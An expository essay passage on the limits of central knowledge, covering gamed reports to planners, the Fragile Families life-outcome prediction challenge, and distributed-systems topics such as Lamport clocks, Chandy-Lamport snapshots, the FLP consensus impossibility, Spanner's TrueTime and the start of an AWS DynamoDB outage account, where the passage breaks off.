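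Shalizi thinks planners would therefore need constant feedback from the people who use the products. Markets provide it through unsold stock as well as prices, and he knew of no proposed alternative that was as rich and as easy to use. Relying on such feedback is close to Lange's trial-and-error method, which avoids part of the data problem by observing what people do.

### Reports from people with something at stake

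People, unlike thermometers, often gain from a wrong reading. In a talk published by Edge, an online forum for scientists and writers, the speaker says this makes measuring people in business a contest, in which a significant percentage of them fight back and try to change how they are measured.

A factory manager who could produce 120 tonnes may report a capacity of 100, for fear of a higher quota. Another may meet a quota with goods that don't work. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review: Red Plenty* (2014) observes that a Soviet manager judged on quantity did better with ten million defective products than with 9,999,999 excellent ones. People can also change the facts being recorded. When the owner of a worthless website fills it with popular search terms, the search engine records the words correctly, but those words no longer indicate a useful page.

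Economists have designed rules under which people do best by telling the truth, so Shalizi is too pessimistic when he writes that there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners. Suppose several firms submit sealed bids for a machine, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A firm to which the machine is worth $100,000 should bid exactly that. Bidding less would not lower the price if the firm won, and might lose it the chance to buy the machine for less than $100,000. Bidding more would change the result only if the firm beat a rival that had bid more than $100,000, and then it would overpay. The auctioneer thus learns what the machine is worth to the firm without being able to check. But the rule works only if the firms don't collude, and it reveals only the figure that the auctioneer asked for.

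It is hard to say how much false reports damaged Soviet planning. Slate Star Codex describes them as a real but secondary problem, and the allocation of resources as the main failure. AI could help planners check reports against satellite images or electricity use, but it could also help managers produce more convincing false reports.

### Predicting the lives of 4,242 families

Instead of relying on people to report what they will need, a planner could try to predict it from records. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports how well researchers could predict individual lives. The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, which over-represents unmarried parents. Interviewers visited the families repeatedly from the child's birth to age 9, and the resulting file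 held 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

In 2017 Salganik and colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge, which invited other researchers to predict six outcomes for families when a child was 15. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had suffered eviction or material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. Participants saw the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and tested the predictions on families whose outcomes they had kept secret.

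They scored each entry by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average).

A perfect entry scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives exact scores of 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. A score of 0.19 means the typical error was only about 10% smaller than if the team had predicted the average grade for every child.

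For comparison, the organisers used a simple statistical model with four variables. These were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9. The model did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. The teams used widely varying methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best predictions were to the truth.

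A prediction with a low score can still be useful, especially when the event is rare. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 6% of the families used for training had suffered eviction, compared with 21% for job loss. Suppose a model correctly gives a tenth of families a 15% risk of eviction and the rest a 5% risk. Its R² is only about 0.016, yet a charity could use it to find families with three times the risk of the others, though not to tell which of them would lose their homes.

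### Why the errors remained

To find out what the survey had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the most accurate entry had predicted. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

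expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

Irreducible error arises because children with identical survey answers go on to get different grades. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average grade of children with the same answers. Irreducible error is fixed only for a given set of questions, and asking more could reduce it.

Some of the causes came after the last survey used for prediction. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable early childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and worked unsupervised in the basement, where he often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his average that term was 1.75. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered.

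In other cases the survey missed information that existed at the time. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. On the survey, Hennessey chose "not very close", the lowest option, to describe her relationship with her mother, but in the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. These are facts about particular circumstances in Hayek's sense, and the people involved knew them well.

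Asking about everything of this kind would make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables, a model that included only their separate effects and the effects of pairs would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 children. Adding more families would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error.

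The interviews suggest plausible causes but don't prove them, since it is easy to find a reason for bad grades after the event. The competition also doesn't show how predictable a life would be to someone who knew the complete state of the world. If Bella's father died of an illness, for example, a scan might have revealed it years earlier. The competition tested predictions six years ahead for one group of families, using answers to a fixed set of questions, so the entrants were closer to the position of a real planner than to that of Laplace's demon.

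### More records and language models

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used data from the same study to try to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and have so far used half of the families. The median score was 0.03, only 0.01 better than a model with a single variable. Some outcomes were much more predictable, including the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For height, a model using only the child's sex and height at age 9 did almost as well as the best model.

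These methods were conventional, and Cantrell and colleagues leave open whether newer ones would do better. Others hope that language models will use details that a table of numbers leaves out. In *The Book of Life approach*, Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used software they wrote to turn Dutch government records into more than 100 million short biographies, covering 4 million people. A biography can easily describe how James moved to another city, lived there alone for six months and came back to live with Lisa, which a single row of numbers cannot. This answers Hayek's complaint about statistics. But Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that such records are unlikely to include illegal behaviour and do not show how people experience their lives, so the biographies would probably miss much of what mattered to Lola and Hennessey. The paper also does not test predictions made from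 the biographies.

Other researchers do use language models to make predictions. *LifeSentence* (2026) turned each event in a person's life into a short description and trained an existing language model on these descriptions to predict the course of people's lives. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure* (2026) gave six language models profiles of people from an international survey and had them predict how satisfied each person was with life. The predictions varied much less than the real answers but largely preserved the differences between social groups. Some of the reduction in variation is unavoidable, because the best prediction from a short profile is close to the average for similar people. Three of the models ran with their reasoning switched off, which may have made their predictions worse.

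Lundberg and colleagues advise decision-makers to expect inaccurate predictions even as data and algorithms improve. The evidence supports this advice for survey-based predictions several years ahead, but it does not show that people have reached the limit of predictive accuracy in general. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites a tournament in which the best forecasters predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants did at 100 days.

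None of this work on collecting and using data addresses dishonest reports, because the families in the American study had little to gain from misleading the interviewers. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a Dutch competition, a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than the records of the whole population did, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. If a government used the same question to decide who should get a larger flat, some people would answer falsely.

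## The distributed snapshot: recording the state of a running system

A planner can get the wrong total even if every manager reports honestly. Suppose a warehouse in Leeds counts its stock at ten o'clock and then sends a hundred crates to Bristol, where staff count their stock at noon, after the lorry has arrived. Both counts are correct, but their sum includes those hundred crates twice. If Leeds had counted after the lorry left and Bristol before it arrived, the sum would have left the crates out. Getting everyone to count at the same moment, the obvious remedy, is harder than it sounds.

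### No universal present

Light from Mars takes about 12.5 minutes to reach Earth when the planet is at its average distance. An observer on Earth can subtract this delay, but Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity implies that observers in relative motion still disagree about which distant events are simultaneous.

Suppose an alarm sounds on Earth at noon and a generator fails on Mars at 12:03, by Earth's reckoning. A traveller passes Earth at noon, heading for Mars at half the speed of light. After correcting for the time light takes to arrive, the traveller concludes that the generator failed before the alarm sounded, because by the traveller's reckoning the alarm sounded when it was already 12:06:15 on Mars. Neither observer has made a mistake. They would agree that a failure at 12:13 came after the alarm, because a light signal from the alarm could have reached the generator by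 then. Observers can disagree about the order of two events only if neither event could have affected the other.

This effect is tiny between computers on Earth. For a passenger in a jet, the shift between two computers 1,000 km apart is about three billionths of a second, whereas a message between them takes at least three thousandths of a second. Unpredictable message delays are a much bigger problem for computers, but they lead to a similar solution. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport told Communications of the ACM that "at the same time" is relative, while causality is the same for everyone.

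Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, replaced the universal present with a relation called "happened before". Three rules define it:

1. If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

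Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. For example, suppose one computer updates a file and then sends a message to a second computer, which prints the message. The update happened before the printing. If a third computer restarts without having exchanged any messages with the other two, the restart is concurrent with both events, even if it came an hour later by a wall clock. Physicists ask whether a signal could have passed between two events, but Lamport considers only the messages that processes actually send.

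Lamport also showed how to number events so that a cause always has a lower number than its effect. Each process adds one to a counter at every event and attaches the number to its messages. A process that receives a higher number moves its own counter past it. Sorting by these numbers, with a fixed rule for ties, puts all events in a single sequence. The sequence places every cause before its effects, but its order for concurrent events is arbitrary and may differ from the order in which they occurred.

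A process can keep a more informative record by listing how many events in each process it has information about. Suppose three processes have carried out 5, 7 and 4 events. The first process's list might be (5, 6, 2) if it has received information, directly or through other processes, about six events in the second process and two in the third. Schwarz and Mattern, in *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations*, compare such lists with the knowledge of an imaginary "omniscient" observer who learns of every event instantly, and whose list would be (5, 7, 4). They conclude that each process's own list is the best approximation to the omniscient observer's knowledge that anyone inside the system can have.

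### One token, counted twice

The global state of a distributed system consists of the states of all its processes and the messages in transit between them. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) shows how processes can record a global state without stopping their work or sharing a clock. The paper compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds that is too wide for one picture. The photographers cannot all take their pictures at the same instant, and the birds keep moving.

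Their simplest example has two processes, p and q, which pass a single token back and forth. The token is always in one of four places: at p, on its way to q, at q, or on its way back.

Suppose an observer records p while p holds the token. Then p sends the token, and the observer records everything else. The record shows one token at p and another on its way to q. Suppose instead that the observer first records the empty channel from p to q. Then p sends the token, and the observer records both processes and the other channel. This record shows no token. Each entry was correct when the observer made it, but the system can never be in either of the recorded states.

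Clocks solve the problem only if they are accurate enough. *Distributed snapshots*, a set of lecture slides by Anderson and Woos, gives an example in which both computers record their state at noon, but the first computer's clock is a minute fast. The first computer records that it has the token, then sends it on. The second receives it at 11:59 by its own clock and, a minute later, also records having it.

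Such errors can lead to false alarms. *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems* (Babaoğlu and Marzullo, 1993) describes a monitor that asks three servers which requests they have yet to answer. According to the replies, the first server is waiting for the third, the third for the second, and the second for the first. Together they suggest a deadlock, in which each server waits for another and none can continue, although the system was never deadlocked. The error arises because the third server's reply includes a request that the first server sent only after giving its own reply.

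To avoid this, a record must contain no effect without its cause. A cut is a choice of a stopping point in each process's history, and it includes every event up to those points. A cut C is consistent if it satisfies this condition:

if e′ is in C and e happened before e′, then e is also in C.

The cut that produced the false deadlock is inconsistent because it includes the receipt of a request but not its sending. A consistent cut can include the sending of a message without its receipt, since the message may still be on its way. A complete record must then list that message as in transit. The record with no token lacked such an entry.

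### The marker algorithm

Chandy and Lamport obtain a consistent cut by having processes send a special message, called a marker, along the same channels as their ordinary messages. Any process can start a snapshot by recording its own state. The algorithm then has two rules:

1. After recording its state, a process sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else there.
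2. When a marker arrives, a process that has not yet recorded its state does so at once and records that channel as empty. A process that has already recorded its state records the channel as containing the messages that arrived on it since then.

The snapshot is complete when every process has received a marker on every incoming channel. The processes can then send their records to whoever wants the full snapshot.

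The algorithm assumes that channels lose no messages and deliver them in the order they were sent. Delays must be finite but can be arbitrarily long. There must also be a route from a process that starts the snapshot to every other process. The lecture notes *Global States* (Blanton, 2026) add that no process may fail during the snapshot. Order matters because the marker separates messages sent before the sender recorded its state from those sent afterwards. If a later message could overtake the marker, the receiver might record the effects of a message that the sender's record does not show as sent.

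The table below shows the algorithm recording the state of two bank branches, P and Q, which hold $800 in total. The sequence of events follows one of Chandy and Lamport's examples, with payments replacing their abstract messages.

| Event | Money at P | Money at Q | Money in transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P records $500 and sends a marker to Q | $500 | $300 | none |
| P sends $50 to Q | $450 | $300 | $50 to Q |
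| Q sends $100 to P | $450 | $200 | $50 to Q, $100 to P |
| P receives the $100 | $550 | $200 | $50 to Q |
| Q receives the marker, records $200 and sends a marker to P | $550 | $200 | $50 to Q |
| Q receives the $50 | $550 | $250 | none |
| P receives Q's marker | $550 | $250 | none |

Q records the channel from P as empty, because the $50 is behind the marker. P records the channel from Q as containing $100, which arrived after P recorded its own balance and before Q's marker. The snapshot therefore shows $500 at P, $200 at Q and $100 on its way to P. The total is correct, but no row of the table shows this combination.

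### A state that may never have occurred

The snapshot is still useful because the system could have passed through the recorded state. If Q had sent its $100 before P sent its $50, the branches would have had $500 and $200, with $100 on its way to P, as in the snapshot. P's payment would then have brought them to the state in the table's third row. The two payments were concurrent, so reversing their order changes nothing that either branch sent or received.

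Chandy and Lamport prove that this always works. They divide all events into those that a process carried out before recording its own state and those it carried out after. Suppose that an "after" event at one process comes immediately before a "before" event at another. The first could have affected the second only by sending a message that the second received. But the sender's marker would have arrived ahead of that message, so the receiver would have recorded its state before receiving it. The second event would then have been an "after" event too, which contradicts the assumption. The two events are therefore independent, so one can swap them. Repeating such swaps produces a possible history in which every "before" event precedes every "after" event, and the recorded state is the state between the two groups.

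The system could therefore have reached the recorded state from its state when the snapshot began, and could have gone on from there to its state when the snapshot ended. This makes snapshots useful as backups. After a breakdown, the bank could restart from the recorded state without losing or creating money, although P would have to repeat its $50 payment. However, a restarted system may not do what the original did if its processes can make different choices.

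Nobody inside an asynchronous system can generally tell whether the recorded state really occurred. Babaoğlu and Marzullo say that only an omniscient external observer could identify the sequence of global states that the system passed through. Even if P and Q compared records of everything they had sent and received, they would not know which of them had paid first. The true order of concurrent events is therefore not even distributed knowledge, unlike the facts about an economy that Hayek thought no single mind could collect.

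### Lasting and passing conditions

A stable property stays true once it becomes true. Examples are a calculation having finished, the only token being lost, and a group of processes being deadlocked (assuming nobody intervenes). A snapshot is enough to detect such a property, even if the recorded state never occurred.

Suppose a snapshot starts at noon and ends two seconds later. If the recorded state shows a deadlock, the system is deadlocked when the snapshot ends, because deadlock persists and the end state is reachable from the recorded one. If the recorded state shows no deadlock, there was none at noon, because the recorded state is reachable from the noon state and a deadlock would have persisted. A deadlock may still have arisen during the two seconds, but a later snapshot would detect it.

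Snapshots work much less well for conditions that come and go, such as two servers having equally long queues. Imagine that server P's queue grows from 3 jobs to 4 while server Q's shrinks from 6 to 4. The changes are concurrent, and messages between the servers ensure that neither queue changes again until both have reached 4. (The numbers come from an example in Babaoğlu and Marzullo.) There are two possible histories:

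| Which queue changed first | Lengths of P's and Q's queues |
|---|---|
| P's | (3, 6), then (4, 6), then (4, 4) |
| Q's | (3, 6), then (3, 4), then (4, 4) |

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the difference was ever exactly 2. A snapshot might record (4, 6) and suggest that it was, even though Q's queue changed first. Or it might record (3, 6) and miss the moment when the load was balanced. Even if it records (4, 4), the queues may have changed by the time the engineer sees the result.

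Even observers who receive true reports of every event can disagree about whether the system was ever in a given state. Schwarz and Mattern consider two such observers, who receive the reports in different orders that both respect causality. One sees P's queue change first and concludes that the difference was 2 at some point. The other sees Q's change first and concludes that it never was. Neither has evidence that the other is wrong.

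### What possibly held and what definitely held

*Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (Cooper and Marzullo, 1991) replaces the unanswerable question with two that a monitor can answer. A condition possibly held if it is true at some point in at least one history consistent with what the processes reported. It definitely held if every such history has a point where it is true. In the example, the difference was possibly 2. The load was definitely balanced at some moment, because both histories include (4, 4).

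The engineer can't learn from a "definitely" verdict when the load was balanced or whether it still is. The load may also have been unbalanced at other times, so a condition can definitely have held while its opposite possibly held too. Schwarz and Mattern prove that "possibly" and "definitely" coincide for stable properties, which stay true once they become true. If such a property holds at some point in one possible history, it eventually holds in all of them.

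Knowing only that something possibly happened can be enough to act on. Suppose engineers test a set of traffic lights and find that two were possibly green at once. The lights may have changed in a safe order that time, but nothing in the system ensured it, so the engineers have found a fault.

Checking every possible history can take a very long time. If there are n processes with up to k events each, the number of global states can be on the order of kⁿ. For 10 processes with 100 events each, that is 10²⁰ states, which would take a computer about 3,000 years to check at a billion per second. A program can check some conditions much faster, such as two particular lights both being green, because it can look for each part separately.

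Cooper and Marzullo also describe a way to detect that a condition holds now. Before a process does something that might make the condition false, it notifies the monitor and waits. The monitor collects the latest reports and checks the condition before letting the process continue. This requires little computation, but the monitor can determine the present state only by preventing it from changing. They warn that the delays can make the condition more or less likely to occur, so the monitor may observe behaviour that it has caused.

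These limits apply in full only to systems without usable clocks, and many real systems have clocks that agree closely. If every clock is within a millisecond of the correct time, an event stamped five milliseconds before another definitely came first. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* uses such comparisons to rule out some of the possible histories. A monitor can then sometimes establish that a condition definitely held in one specific global state. An engineer can usually tell whether two queues were equal for a second, but not whether they were equal for a tenth of a millisecond. Good clocks do not make the reports arrive sooner, so the monitor still learns only about past states.

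### Snapshots without a connection

The marker algorithm cannot finish while a broken cable separates some processes from the rest, because the markers cannot get through. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) examines what the separated processes can still report about the whole system's state. Its general principle is that processes need no coordination when later information can add to their answers but never contradict them. In an election with three voters and two candidates, for example, an official can safely announce that Ann has won after counting two votes for her, but has to wait after counting only one vote.

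Hellerstein proves that disconnected processes can each keep providing consistent cuts. Each process includes in its cut every update it knows of and everything that happened before those updates. Later messages cannot add a missing cause to an event that has already happened, so the cut remains consistent. It may be badly out of date about the processes on the other side of the disconnection, but it will not show a token in two places.

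The processes cannot, however, guarantee that all their snapshots fit into a single order of events. Suppose the line between the Leeds and Bristol warehouses fails. Each warehouse receives a new crate and then takes a snapshot of the total stock. The Leeds snapshot includes only the new crate in Leeds, and the Bristol snapshot includes only the one in Bristol. Now try to put the four events in one sequence that explains both snapshots:

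- The Leeds crate came before the Leeds snapshot, which includes it.
- The Leeds snapshot came before the Bristol crate, which it leaves out.
- The Bristol crate came before the Bristol snapshot, which includes it.
- The Bristol snapshot came before the Leeds crate, which it leaves out.

The Leeds crate would therefore have to arrive before itself. Each snapshot is a consistent cut, but neither can show an earlier state than the other. Better software can't avoid this, because neither warehouse could have known about the other's crate when it answered. To guarantee a single order, at least one of them would have to wait until the line was restored. A central office could put all requests in order, but a warehouse cut off from the office would also have to wait.

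If the warehouses do answer separately, they can merge their snapshots once the line is working again. Combining two consistent cuts of the same history always produces another consistent cut, and the merged snapshot includes both crates. But any decisions either warehouse made in the meantime will have relied on a total that left out one crate.

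## The server that does not answer: slow or failed

The Leeds office asks the Bristol warehouse for its stock total and gets no reply. The computer in Bristol may have crashed, or it may only be slow. In an asynchronous system, which has no upper limit on delays, these two possibilities look the same from Leeds however long the office waits. On the possible-worlds definition, Leeds therefore never knows that Bristol has crashed.

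A reply would show that Bristol was working when it replied, though it might have crashed since. Silence is informative only if delays have a known limit. If messages always arrive within one second and a working computer always responds within two, four seconds of silence mean that Bristol has failed.

### Agreeing on one bit

Not knowing whether one computer has crashed can stop a group from making a simple joint decision. Suppose computers in Leeds, Bristol and York each handle part of an order, and all three must either accept it or cancel it. Computer scientists call this the consensus problem. Each computer starts with a value, 0 or 1, and may later make a final choice of 0 or 1. All the working computers that decide must choose the same value. Both values must be possible outcomes, which rules out a protocol that always chooses 0.

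*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous system if even one process may crash. In a deterministic protocol, a process's state and the message it receives determine what it does next. The processes have no synchronised clocks and cannot detect a crash, but the paper's other assumptions make a decision easier to reach. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though possibly late and out of order. No process lies, and a process can send a message to all the others in a single step. The protocol has to ensure only that at least one process eventually decides.

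### A schedule that never reaches a decision

The proof follows the system from one global state to the next. A state is open if the system could still end up deciding either 0 or 1, and settled if only one of these remains possible, even if no process has decided yet. (Fischer and colleagues call these states bivalent and univalent.)

The first step is to show that some starting state is open. Suppose every starting state were settled, and that the three computers would decide 0 if they all started with 0 and 1 if they all started with 1. Changing the starting values one at a time takes us from 000 to 001, 011 and 111. At some step, changing one computer's value, say York's, switches the outcome from 0 to 1. But if York were silent from the beginning, the other two would have to decide without it, because it might have crashed, and they would make the same decision whichever value York had.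 So the outcome could not have depended on York's value alone, which is a contradiction.

The second step is to show that the system can deliver any waiting message and still be in an open state, if it may take some other steps first. Suppose that delivering a certain message always settled the outcome. Then there would be two states, one step apart, such that delivering the message in the earlier state settles on 0 and delivering it in the later state settles on 1. There are two cases:

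- If the step and the message involve different processes, their order makes no difference, just as it made no difference which bank branch paid first. Both orders lead to the same state, which cannot have settled on both 0 and 1.
- If both involve the same process, say York, the outcome depends on what York does next. Suppose York pauses. The others must eventually decide without it, since it may have crashed. But York can still wake up and take either course, one of which leads to 0 and the other to 1. Both outcomes are then still possible after the others have decided, which is a contradiction.

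An endless history without a decision is now easy to construct. It starts in an open state and goes through the processes in turn. Each process receives its oldest waiting message, after whatever other steps are needed to keep the state open. Every process keeps running and every message arrives, but no process ever decides.

No process crashes in this history. The protocol fails because it has to allow for a crash, and the processes can never determine that none has occurred.

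### What the theorem leaves open

By the theorem, every protocol has at least one history without a decision, but such a history need not be likely. The network would have to keep delivering messages forever in an order that prevents a decision. The theorem allows protocols that never produce two different decisions, but they cannot also guarantee that a decision will come.

Fischer and colleagues write that their result does not rule out practical solutions to such problems. They do conclude that each of the protocols databases used at the time must have a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a delay at one process can make all the others wait indefinitely.

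They also show that the timing of the crash matters. If a majority of the processes are working at the start and none of them crashes later, a protocol can guarantee a decision, even if no process knows in advance which others are dead. With five processes, each waits for messages from two others and then sends everyone a list of those two. From these lists, the working processes can all identify the same group of at least three, and they decide by applying a fixed rule to that group's starting values.

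Researchers have found several ways round the theorem by changing its assumptions. The survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists randomness, timing assumptions, failure detectors and stronger means of synchronisation.

### Delays with an unknown limit

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies systems between those with a known limit on delays and those with no limit. In one version, delays have a limit but nobody knows it. In the other, everyone knows the limit, but it holds only from some unknown time onwards, perhaps after network congestion has cleared. Guessing a limit and treating every slower process as failed would not be enough, because if the guess were too low, every process would soon be treated as failed.

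Their protocols never let two working processes disagree, however long the delays, and they guarantee a decision once the limit has held long enough for them to finish.

To tolerate t crashes, such a protocol needs at least 2t + 1 servers. Suppose four servers, two in Leeds and two in Bristol, had to tolerate two crashes, and the line between the cities was very slow. Each pair would have to decide alone in case the other had crashed, so the pairs might decide differently. Five servers avoid this by requiring three to agree, because any two groups of three share a member. If the limit is known and always holds, the servers can tolerate any number of crashes, because a server that is still silent after the limit must have crashed.

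### Tossing coins

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, makes no assumptions about timing but allows the processes to act at random. There are N processes, of which fewer than half may crash. If t is the greatest number of crashes the protocol must tolerate, a process can safely wait for N − t messages, but waiting for more might mean waiting forever. Each round has three steps:

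1. Every process sends its current value to all the processes and waits for N − t values.
2. If more than N/2 of the values it receives are the same, it proposes that value to everyone. Otherwise it sends a message without a proposal. It then waits for N − t of these second messages.
3. If it receives more than t proposals, it decides on the proposed value. If it receives at least one, it adopts that value for the next round. If it receives none, it tosses a coin to choose its next value.

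Two values cannot both have a majority, so all the proposals in a round are for the same value. If one process receives more than t proposals, every other process receives at least one, because each misses at most t messages. They all adopt the value and decide on it in the next round.

If no process decides, the coins may still give every process the same value. With three processes, this has at least a one in eight chance of happening in each round, even if an opponent who can see the coins controls the order of the messages. The chance that 50 rounds pass without agreement is therefore at most about one in 800. The endless history of Fischer and colleagues is still possible, but its probability is zero. Ben-Or warns that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of processes, although it stays constant if the number of crashes grows no faster than the square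 root of the number of processes.

### Detectors that make mistakes

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, give each process a failure detector, a component that keeps a list of the processes it suspects of having crashed. The list may be wrong, it may change, and different processes may have different lists. If a majority of the processes keep working, two properties are enough for consensus:

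- Completeness: for every process that crashes, some working process eventually suspects it permanently.
- Accuracy: from some time onwards, there is at least one working process that no working process suspects.

Engineers usually build detectors from time-outs. Every process regularly sends the others a message to show that it is running. If York hears nothing from Leeds for one second, it suspects Leeds. If a message then arrives after three seconds, York stops suspecting Leeds and extends its waiting time to, say, four seconds. If delays eventually stay within some limit, York's waiting time will grow long enough to cover them. No program could provide both properties in a fully asynchronous system, because that would contradict the theorem. A detector therefore introduces timing assumptions indirectly, and Harvard's lecture notes *Failure detectors* describe the detectors in most systems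 as an abstraction of time.

The processes never have to identify which of them have crashed. A detector may make infinitely many mistakes, and every other process may suspect a working process throughout. If the detectors do not meet the two properties, the group may fail to reach a decision, but it will never reach two different ones. Chandra and Toueg also cite a proof that no weaker information about crashes would be enough.

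An earlier system called Isis forced any process it suspected of having failed to crash. Its reports of failure were therefore always correct, like those of the servant who switched off the lamp before saying it was off.

### Waiting out the error in a clock

Google's database Spanner keeps copies of its data in several data centres. For each group of copies, a leader proposes changes, and a majority of the copies must accept them. The leader holds a lease that lasts ten seconds unless the other copies extend it. If the leader stops responding, the others wait until its lease has definitely expired and then choose a new leader. They don't need to determine whether the old one has crashed.

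In *Spanner*, Corbett, Dean and colleagues (2012) tested this by shutting down all the servers in the location that held the leaders. When they did so without warning, the rate of reads dropped almost to zero and took about ten seconds to recover. The rate fell by only 3–4% when the leaders had time to hand over their role first.

Leases depend on clocks, and no clock is exactly right. Spanner's clock system, TrueTime, therefore returns an interval that should always contain the correct time. Half the width of the interval is the error bound, ε. Every 30 seconds, each machine compares its clock with several reference clocks, some based on GPS and others on atomic clocks, because the two kinds fail for different reasons. Between comparisons, TrueTime allows for drift of up to 200 microseconds per second, or 6 milliseconds in 30 seconds. The delay in reaching the reference clocks adds about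 1 millisecond. In 2012, ε therefore rose from about 1 to 7 milliseconds between comparisons and fell back with each one.

Spanner uses these intervals to put transactions in order. The Google engineer Doug Judd gives an example of the error that could otherwise occur (*Spanner under the hood*, 2023). One machine gives a transaction the timestamp 1000, and then a machine with a slow clock gives a second transaction the timestamp 995. A snapshot of the database as of 995 includes the second transaction but not the first. If the first caused the second, the snapshot is not a consistent cut. Lamport's counters would prevent the error if the two machines had exchanged messages, but not if a customer saw the first result and phoned a colleague, who then started the second transaction.

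Spanner's solution is to give each transaction the latest time in the machine's current interval, and to hide the result until the whole interval has moved past that timestamp. Here is an example with an ε of 4 milliseconds:

| Correct time (ms) | Interval on the machine | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | A: 996 to 1004 | Gives the first transaction the timestamp 1004 |
| 1008 | A: 1004 to 1012 | Is about to release the result |
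| 1009 | B: 1002 to 1010 | Gives the second transaction the timestamp 1010 |

B's clock is 3 milliseconds slow, but the order is still right. The first timestamp is always earlier than the moment of release, and the second is never earlier than the start of the second transaction. Neither machine needs the exact time. Guaranteeing the order requires a wait of about 2ε, or 8 milliseconds in the example.

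This wait overlaps with the time the copies need to accept the change, so it often adds no delay. In one test, Corbett and colleagues measured about 5 milliseconds for the wait and 9 for the copies. By 2023, according to Judd, ε was below 1 millisecond 99% of the time, and the vast majority of transactions needed no extra wait. Google Cloud's *TrueTime and external consistency* describes a version for customers' own computers, which have no GPS receivers or atomic clocks. This version calculates the interval from the clocks' possible drift and the time a message takes to travel to a time server and back.

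### When the error bound is wrong

A machine that loses contact with the reference clocks reports a wider interval, so Spanner becomes slower but stays correct. For example, ε rose for about an hour when Google shut down two reference clocks at one data centre for maintenance. Google Cloud's *Release notes* (2026) describe a fault in the version of Spanner that customers run on their own computers, in which the time servers kept taking over from one another and the interval grew suddenly. Google fixed this in June 2026.

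A clock that drifts faster than TrueTime assumes is more dangerous, because the interval may not contain the correct time. Corbett and colleagues considered this a minor risk, since faulty processors were six times as common as faulty clocks. But *Sundial* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports that a cooling failure at a data centre made clocks drift faster than the assumed limit, and operators had to shut down many machines. Heat can affect thousands of clocks at once, so the rarity of individual faults is little reassurance.

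Li and colleagues also found a version of the slow-or-failed problem among clocks. Suppose clock C sets itself by clock B, and B sets itself by clock A. If A fails, B detects this but keeps sending the time to C, and C cannot detect the failure. C must therefore report a wide interval even when A is working. If a repair can take 100 milliseconds, a drift of 200 microseconds per second adds 20 microseconds to C's error bound.

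In the Sundial system, a clock passes on the time only when it has just received it from the clock above, so if A fails, B stops sending too. Messages normally arrive about every 100 microseconds, so C soon detects that they have stopped and switches to a backup source. This kept ε at about 100 nanoseconds in tests on more than 500 machines, even when parts of the network failed.

*Firefly* (Dalal and Li, 2026) reports that a newer Google system keeps the clocks of network cards in a data centre within 10 nanoseconds of one another. This figure describes how closely the clocks agree, and does not guarantee a limit on how far they are from the correct time.

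### The out-of-date plan

On the night of 19 October 2025, a delayed program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, set off an outage of about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how the outage began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. A computer connecting to DynamoDB first looks up the database's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. DynamoDB runs on so many machines that AWS uses software to keep its DNS records up to date.

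One component, the Planner, regularly issues a new plan for sharing traffic among the machines. Three others, called Enactors, work independently in separate locations. Each takes the latest plan and applies it to DynamoDB's addresses one after another. With three Enactors, the records stay current even if one of them fails. The outage began as follows (the plan numbers are invented):

1. The first Enactor took plan 100, checked that it was newer than the last plan applied, and started work. It made this check only once.
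2. The first Enactor then ran into unusually long delays, while the Planner issued many newer plans.
3. The second Enactor took plan 150, quickly applied it to every address, and began deleting plans that were much older.
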